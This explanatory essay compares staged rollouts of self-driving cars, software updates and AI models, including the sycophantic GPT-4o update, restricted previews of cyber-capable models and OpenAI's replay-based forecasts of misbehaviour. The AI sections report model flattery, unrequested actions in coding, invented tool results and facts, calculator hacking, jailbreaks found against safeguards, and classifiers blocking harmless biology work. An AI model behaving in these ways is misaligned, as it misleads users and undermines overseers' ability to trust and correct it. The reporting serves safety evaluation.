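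The second part is engineering rigour. The car's conventional software should meet established safety standards, and engineers should avoid known errors, such as training a machine-learning system on the data reserved for testing it. Such rigour could also help justify a value of P, although Koopman and Wagner warn that good practices do not guarantee a safe car.

Third, the developer collects safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. For example, if the case claims that the car leaves cyclists enough room, the developer would count how often it passes them too closely. Such an indicator can show that part of the safety case is wrong before anyone is hurt, whereas Bishop and colleagues' formula does not account for near misses.

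The fourth part is a safety culture strong enough to make the developer act on bad news. Koopman and Wagner warn developers not to launch with low standards in the belief that later updates will fix the bugs. They also say that developers should not neglect well-established practice elsewhere in the car just because good practice in machine learning is still developing.

Positive Trust Balance gives no formula for how quickly a fleet may grow, and outsiders can't easily measure a company's safety culture. A regulator could use the confidence horizon to cap the fleet's growth, and stop expansion sooner if near misses contradict the safety case.

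## How did self-driving cars get from trials to public service?

Regulators have controlled the growth of self-driving fleets with permits rather than formulas. California is a useful example because two state agencies approve the permit stages separately, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has gone through all of them. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

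### From simulation to the road

Simulation puts nobody at risk, so developers need no permit for it, and they can use it to test crashes they could never stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing a speeding or drunk driver with software that obeys the speed limit removes the cause of the crash.

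The next stage is testing on a closed track, where the software controls a real car. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, require a company to first test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble, as closely as practicable, their operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which they are meant to drive. The company decides whether the cars are safe enough to leave the track.

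After that, each stage needs a permit. The DMV's first rules for cars with safety drivers took effect in September 2014, and it added rules for driverless cars in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The DMV adopted new versions of both sets of rules in April 2026. The table shows what a company now needs to run ordinary driverless passenger cars.

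| Stage | DMV permit | Road miles required first | May the company charge fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with a safety driver | Drivered testing | None | No |
| Driverless tests | Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | No |
| Public driverless service | Deployment | 50,000 without a driver | Yes, with a second agency's approval |
| New areas, road types or much higher speeds | Amended deployment | 25,000 in the new conditions | Yes, with a second agency's approval |

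The second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates passenger services. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes pilot schemes, which began in 2018 and allow only free rides, and deployment schemes, which were authorised in 2020 and allow fares.

While a safety driver is in the car, the most useful evidence comes from mistakes that the driver corrects. These mistakes can reveal a risk before it causes a crash, but nobody can be sure what would have happened without the correction. Driverless tests show whether the car can cope alone, and whether it gets stuck and blocks traffic. Companies often begin with their own employees as passengers, who can describe the car's odd behaviour to the engineers. Public service then adds passengers who choose their own destinations and don't know how the car works.

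The required distances are too short to identify any but very dangerous cars. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, by the estimate discussed below. A car five times as dangerous would still have about a 39 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely on other evidence. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, which covers deployment, a company must also submit a safety case, and the DMV may consult outside experts about it. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must now report system failures, hard braking and stranded cars.

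Early public service was very limited. In June 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received the CPUC's first permit to charge for driverless rides. According to TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE*, the permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 miles per hour, between 10 pm and 6 am, and not in heavy rain or fog. These limits reduced the risk, but as a result the service produced no evidence about busy daytime streets.

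A million driverless miles is weak evidence that a car is safer than a human driver. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) lists two collisions serious enough to report to the police. American drivers average about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a car as safe as the average human driver would have had about a 36 percent chance of two or fewer.

### Waymo's record on city streets

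By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of more than 1,000. These figures include every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

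| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's own researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. They included only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes.

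The researchers also had to count crashes the same way for Waymo cars and human drivers. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. When a Waymo car hits a human driver's car, Waymo's fleet has one crashed vehicle. A benchmark that counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Another adjustment favours Waymo. The company must report every injury crash, but US regulators estimate that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, so the researchers raised the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use this correction and still show large reductions.

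San Francisco accounts for about 59 percent of the crashes Waymo says it avoided. The city's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. If the true San Francisco rate were half that benchmark, the overall reduction would still be about 76 percent.

So errors of this size would not account for the result. Waymo has also published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, although Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. That measure includes minor crashes, so it can't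 be compared directly with the 82 percent figure.

The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows how Waymo compares with the traffic it joins, but not with a careful driver. Waymo combines many versions of its software because a single version has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison, but this means a new version could be worse without changing the total much.

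Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to show whether they have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of their 275-million-mile requirement. Waymo says that it can't yet make a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its cars had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. A car that avoids most serious crashes is probably no worse than human drivers at avoiding fatal ones, but there isn't yet enough data to confirm this.

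### New roads and the freeway ban

*An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (Arief, Glynn and Zhao, 2018) proposed a method for deciding where a company should expand its service next. The method estimates the risk of driving in each setting, meaning a group of routes at a particular time of day. Cars can drive in a setting only if a weighted sum of its estimated risk and the average error in the estimates so far stays below a fixed limit. As the error falls, riskier settings become available, and the method sends the cars to the available setting expected to provide the most information.

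In a numerical experiment with 16 groups of routes and eight periods of the day, the method reached the required accuracy after 100 trips, while choosing settings at random took 564. But the experiment used records of human driving instead of a self-driving car. It also began with 25 randomly chosen settings, so even this cautious method starts by taking some unmeasured risks. Nor can the method detect a danger that its categories leave out. For example, it might treat an ordinary freeway and one with closed lanes as the same route.

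Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into active freeway construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo issued a recall, which for a self-driving car usually means a software update. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had passed signs marking the ramps as closed.

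The problem came back in November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get around police who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November because of "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

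Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes.

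Waymo's safety comparison did not reveal this problem because it covered city streets but not freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles. Testing under the DMV's current rule might not have revealed it either. At 60 miles per hour, a car can cover the required 25,000 miles in about 420 hours, and it may meet few closures in that time.

Still, the authorities acted on near misses. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV could also restrict only the part of the service that had gone wrong, so Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. The 2026 rules allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size, area, hours or types of road, and to lift the limits once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. But the repair after May did not prevent similar incidents six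 months later.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise lost much more after a single crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but the software did not detect that she was under the car.

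Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the officials the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

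On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The following year Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists a Cruise permit as suspended.

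One crash is weak evidence of how often a fleet will injure people, but a misleading account of it can undermine all the company's other evidence. The DMV depends on companies for mileage figures, failure reports and safety cases. If officials can't trust a company to describe a crash they already know about, they have little reason to trust its account of near misses that nobody else saw. The 2026 rules still let the DMV immediately suspend the permit of a company that misrepresents safety information.

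The comparison with Waymo is limited because a Cruise car had seriously injured someone, while Waymo's freeway incidents had caused no serious injuries. Cruise might have lost its permits for a time even if it had been completely open.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying release is also dangerous, because human drivers continue to kill people while developers test. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared how many people would die on US roads if self-driving cars were released once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with how many would die if release waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They repeated the comparison under many assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them.

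In one study, releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly every case over the short term and in every case over the long term. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives, and over the long term it was often more than half a million. Waymo cites the study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

A simplified example shows why waiting for safer cars can lead to more deaths. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars could take over a tenth of its driving. With human drivers, that tenth would account for 4,000 deaths a year. Self-driving cars that were 10 percent safer would prevent 400 of those deaths, so a five-year wait would mean 2,000 more people killed. Releasing better cars after the wait would not make up for those deaths if the cars released early had improved just as much by then. Waiting would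 save more lives only if early release slowed progress, for instance because a terrible crash turned the public against the technology.

The main objection is that no developer could show before release that its cars had met the 10 percent threshold, given the distances Kalra and Paddock had calculated. If the cars in the example were actually 30 percent more dangerous than human drivers, they would kill an extra 1,200 people a year. If the chance of this is more than one in four, early release increases deaths on average until someone finds out.

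This objection is strongest against releasing a large fleet all at once. If a small fleet were 30 percent more dangerous than human drivers, it would have caused about 39 deaths after 2.75 billion miles, nine more than human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Analysts would then have about an even chance of detecting the difference with 95 percent confidence. Injuries and near misses would probably reveal the problem much sooner.

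But a small fleet doesn't save many lives either. Over the same 2.75 billion miles, cars that were 10 percent safer would prevent only three deaths. RAND's model shows many lives saved because it assumes large fleets driving for many years. That is a reason to start early and learn quickly, but not to expand before the evidence supports it.

### People who never agreed to take part

Trials of driverless cars can kill pedestrians, cyclists and road workers, who did not choose to take part. Passengers do choose to ride, and a company that wants to carry them must give the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) a plan for their safety.

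California's rules keep local governments informed about self-driving cars but give them no veto. Before driverless tests begin, a company must tell local authorities in writing which roads it will use, when the tests will start and how many cars will take part. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid services in San Francisco although city officials objected.

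Van de Poel wants a democratically legitimate body to approve such trials, and state agencies could count as one. One argument for letting them decide is that a car service that needed permission from every town might never be able to run between towns. But the risks of a trial fall mostly on the people who live or work where it takes place, while voters across the state share the benefits of the technology.

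Defenders of these trials can reply that nobody consents to sharing the road with drunk drivers either. They can also point out that Waymo's cars have had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 predicted by the human benchmark. Pedestrians in those cities have probably benefited as a group. But the comparison leaves out freeways, so we can't use it to tell whether Waymo's cars made workers safer on the closed stretches of freeway they entered. A low average injury rate is also little justification for injuring someone through a fault that the company could have found on a track.

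The 2026 rules give people on the street some protection. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must tell its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the company must respond within 72 hours. A company that tests on public roads must also be able to pay $5 million in damages, which can compensate people injured in a trial but gives them no say in whether the trial takes place.

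## What do staged rollouts of software and AI models catch and miss?

Waymo took years to get through California's permit stages, whereas a software company can send a new version to 1 percent of its users in the morning and to everyone by evening. If the version fails, the company can often withdraw it within minutes. Staged rollouts are therefore practical for almost every software change. They work well for failures that a computer can count, such as crashes, but a chatbot's bad advice is harder to count.

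### How a canary release works

Canary releases are named after the canaries that coal miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas. Engineers install the new version on a few servers and send them a small random share of traffic, perhaps 1 percent. For comparison, they send another 1 percent to freshly started servers running the old version, because a server that has been running for weeks may behave differently from a new one even with the same software. They choose the traffic at random because, if only the company's own staff used the new version, any difference between the groups might come from the staff rather than the software.

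Before the canary starts, engineers choose what to measure and write down which results will stop the rollout. If the new version does worse than the rules allow, an automatic rollback returns its traffic to the old one. If it does well enough, its share of traffic might rise to 5 percent, then 25 percent, then 100 percent.

Engineers fix the rules in advance because chance alone will sometimes make a good version look bad. Suppose they treat a difference as real if chance would produce one that large only 5 percent of the time. If they check ten times during the test and stop at the first such difference, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 percent. If they check 20 independent measurements once each, it rises to 64 percent. Engineers who want to launch may also explain away a bad result, which is easier when nobody has defined one beforehand.

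Rollback has limits too. If the new version has already saved customers' data in a format the old version can't read, returning to the old version may do more damage than continuing with the new one.

### How much traffic a canary needs

Suppose the old version fails on 0.1 percent of requests, and engineers want to notice if the new one fails on 0.2 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real doubling, which statisticians call 80 percent power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of requests needed in each group is roughly

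n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The test needs about 23,500 requests per group, in which the old version would fail about 24 times and the new one about 47. A service that handles a million requests an hour would send 10,000 of them to a 1 percent canary, so the test would take about two hours and twenty minutes.

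Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the failure rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.11 percent, each group needs about 1.65 million requests, or nearly a week at the same pace. The formula also assumes that requests are independent. If a few customers cause most of the failures, engineers need more traffic than the formula gives.

Canaries usually miss rare faults. A fault that affects one request in a million has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 requests. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need 3 million requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, which would take this canary twelve and a half days. Even then they might not recognise it, because those requests would also produce about 3,000 ordinary failures. After a full rollout, the fault would occur about 24 times a day.

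A short canary also misses slow faults. A program that gradually uses up memory and crashes after a week will pass a two-hour test. Other faults depend on scale. If a new version sends twice as many queries to a shared database, a 1 percent canary adds only 1 percent to the database's load, but a full rollout doubles it.

### Two updates that went everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed did so again whenever they started and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

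The update was a data file describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. Files of this type could refer to 21 values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the file type in March and then released several such files without trouble, because none of them checked the 21st value. One of the July files did, so Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker for these files had let this one through.

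CrowdStrike let customers run older versions of Falcon's code while others tried the newest one, but it sent data files to everyone at once because new attacks need a quick response. The faulty file crashed computers almost as soon as they loaded it, so a delay of a few minutes would probably have been enough to notice the problem. If CrowdStrike had started with one in a thousand of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases these files in stages too.

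Google had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, it had added code to the system that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are within customers' limits. Google released the code region by region and saw no problem, because the code would not run until someone added a certain kind of policy. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields went into the system, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and the system crashed in every region. Spotify, Discord and other services that relied on Google Cloud also had outages.

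Google's engineers found the cause within about ten minutes, but its largest regions took almost three hours to recover, partly because so many servers restarted at once that they overloaded another system. A staged release would have prevented that overload and most of the crashes.

Google rolled out the code carefully, but the rollout tested only what the code did at the time. In both outages, software ran for weeks or months with an unnoticed fault until new data triggered it. Companies therefore need to stage changes to data and settings as well as code, and to make sure that the canary uses whatever is new.

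### GPT-2, released by size

AI developers have used the term "staged release" differently, to mean publishing successively larger versions of a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November.

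In a canary release, more and more people get the same system. OpenAI instead gave everyone a more capable version of GPT-2 at each stage, so experience with one version was only indirect evidence about the next. OpenAI also could not roll back a release, because it had no way to recall published weights, and it could not see what people did with the copies they downloaded.

The nine months gave researchers time to study the larger versions. In a Cornell survey, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. That suggested releasing the full model would add little to the danger of fake news. OpenAI also reported finding no strong evidence of misuse, but it had so little means of detecting any that this was weak reassurance. Holding back the full model had limited effect because two researchers from Brown University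 published their own version of it in August.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran its later models on its own servers, so it could test them on a few users and withdraw them if necessary. It withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 after a small trial had wrongly suggested that the update was fit to release.

The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

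Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary ones. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried it seemed to like it.

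OpenAI then decided to release the update because of its good quantitative results, despite a few testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, feedback from users and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

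The A/B test missed the model's flattery because OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the model. People tend to like flattery, so it could improve all of these results. Similar ratings had also helped to train the model, so the test ratings were not an independent check on it.

More users would not have solved this. Suppose 52 percent of people in a test prefer the new version's answers. That result could easily be chance with 1,000 people. With 100,000, it would be almost certain that most users prefer the new version, but even then nobody would know any more about whether its advice was good.

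A better measure could have worked with a very small sample. Testers might give both versions conversations in which a user proposes something rash, then count how often each encourages it. If the old version did so 5 percent of the time and the new one 10 percent, about 430 conversations with each would be enough to detect the difference, according to the formula above. But OpenAI's launch process did not include such a test.

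The timing of the ratings was another problem. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who rates advice to quit their job with a thumbs-up is unlikely to go back and change the rating if quitting turns out badly.

Wide release worked better partly because users could complain in their own words about something OpenAI wasn't measuring. But OpenAI didn't need to give everyone the update to get those complaints. One percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have been 5 million people. If OpenAI had kept the update at that level for a week and read what those users wrote, it might well have found the problem with far fewer people exposed.

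OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. Its planned early trials would rely on volunteers, who may not be typical users but can explain what bothers them, unlike users who only click thumbs-down.

### Two reasons to limit access

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations access to powerful models before the public. They were worried mainly about cyberattacks, because the models had become very good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit. These restricted previews resemble the first stage of a canary release but may have a different purpose.

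| | To keep a dangerous capability from the public | To learn how the model will behave in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get access first | People unlikely to misuse it | A random sample of future users |
| When to give access to more people | When safeguards are strong enough, or defenders have had time to prepare | When there is enough data and no stopping rule has been triggered |
| What a preview without misuse shows | Very little about the public, since the users were chosen for their trustworthiness | That misuse is probably uncommon, if the developer would have detected it |

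Suppose one person in 10,000 would try to use a new model for a cyberattack. A random group of 30,000 people would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A group of 30,000 vetted security staff might include none, because vetting is meant to exclude such people, so the group's good behaviour would not show what the public would do.

A limited group can still reveal a lot if its members use a model as later users will. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by the company's own staff exposed failures that its tests had missed. In response, the company paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring.

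### Claude Mythos

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access to the model. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the first weeks, explains that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model.

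The partners found more than 10,000 serious (high- or critical-severity) vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the progress of that search as of 22 May.

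| Vulnerabilities in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious vulnerabilities reported to the projects | 530 |
| Of these, patched | 75 |

(Some projects asked for reports before anyone had checked them, so the 530 include some that only the model had rated.)

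Anthropic mainly learned that people can't repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteers who maintain open-source software asked Anthropic to slow down. This was useful to learn before wider release, because attackers with the same model would also find flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) complains that almost nothing had been patched, that Anthropic refused to release details, and that journalists had accepted the company's claims too readily. It also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a good reason for some of the secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It also expected more patches to arrive within the usual 90 days before disclosure. Outside firms had checked most of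 the 1,752 open-source findings, but outsiders could not check the partners' total of 10,000. A count of flaws found by one model also doesn't show how many another would have found.

The preview provided much less evidence about whether the public could safely use such a model. The partners' job was to look for vulnerabilities, which is largely what a public version would have to stop most people from doing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 2 June announcement of about 150 more partners, said the company had still not developed sufficiently strong safeguards.

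About a week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with new safeguards that it now considered strong enough. AI systems called classifiers watched for risky requests and passed them to an older, less capable model. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests. In its early data, they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that average doesn't show how much the effect varied between users. The classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist might hardly be able to use the new model for work, even if a novelist never noticed them.

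Anthropic had also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made some progress towards one in a short trial.

But researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, and their report led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return the next day. Anthropic could withdraw the model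 quickly because it ran on servers under its control, but doing so cut off every legitimate user for more than two weeks.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was then preparing to release GPT-5.6, and the US government asked it to begin with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. So this preview, too, was mainly a way to limit access.

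OpenAI accepted the request but objected to making such restrictions permanent, because they keep the best tools from cybersecurity defenders and others. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI gave the government the names of customers and received feedback on them. The critics they cite warn that a process without published criteria or a right of appeal could let the government favour some companies over others. Secret criteria also make a preview less useful as evidence, because outsiders can't tell how the chosen customers differ from everyone else.

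OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the most capable of three versions, says the company wanted to learn whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. Vetted partners' work is a fairly good stress test for the second question, because security staff make many requests that resemble an attacker's and so are more likely than most people to run into unnecessary blocks.

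The preview lasted 13 days. When OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, it published a new account of its safety testing, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The opening summary adds a point missing from the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) two weeks earlier. It reports that the Sol version's safeguards against cyberattacks block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models, and acknowledges that this could inconvenience harmless users. OpenAI therefore gave users an easy way to retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

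OpenAI may have added this because of complaints from preview partners, but it doesn't say so. In the summary and the section on safeguards, OpenAI doesn't credit the partners with finding any particular problem or report how often the safeguards blocked their legitimate work, so it is hard to tell what the preview added to its other evidence. That evidence included a forecast of the model's behaviour based on recorded ChatGPT conversations.

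The card does give detailed results from deliberate attacks on the safeguards by people and programs. OpenAI's strongest automated attack initially succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after the company improved the safeguards. Four private testing organisations began work on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and OpenAI addressed everything they found before the public launch. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find more.

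### Do vetted partners resemble later users?

Both groups of partners differed from the public in their skills and motives. Anthropic chose its additional partners because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Such organisations have skilled staff who can check the model's findings, and good reasons not to misuse it. A small business with no security team may trust a wrong answer, and a criminal will look for ways around the safeguards.

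OpenAI's partners used GPT-5.6 through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and through the company's API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software, but not in ChatGPT. They could therefore provide evidence about coding, where OpenAI's tests had shown GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take actions users had not requested. But they were much less likely to notice a fault like GPT-4o's, which affected people who asked a chatbot for personal advice.

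A developer could follow the vetted preview with a canary release to a random 1 percent of the public, with all the safeguards on. That would show how often the safeguards block ordinary work, and whether the model fails in ways that matter only to people outside the partner group. But for a service as large as ChatGPT was in 2025, 1 percent means 5 million people, and an attacker could open many accounts to improve the odds of selection. A random stage therefore doesn't keep a dangerous capability away from attackers, so the safeguards have to be strong before it begins. Deliberate attacks by testers such as AISI are better evidence of that strength than weeks of good behaviour by trusted partners.

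## Can recorded field data stand in for a rollout?

In replay, the developer tests a new model on conversations that users have already had with an older one. This exposes no users to a faulty model, whereas even a 1 percent canary of ChatGPT would expose millions. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation, and used it to produce the forecast of GPT-5.6's behaviour that it published with the model.

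### How Deployment Simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI made public in June 2026. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and deletes everything after each one, including the old model's reply. The candidate model, which OpenAI is considering releasing, then writes its own reply.

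An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and adds any important ones to a list of known kinds. Another AI model grades every reply against the list. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain hate speech, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. Once the candidate is in use, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

OpenAI's usual safety tests, called Challenging Prompts, consist of conversations that made earlier models misbehave. They measure how a model handles hard cases but not how often those cases arise. Replaying logged conversations tests the model on the mix of cases recorded in actual use.

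### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for three releases. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, and later improved the method and revised the forecasts, still without having looked at the results.

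OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, made by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
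|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

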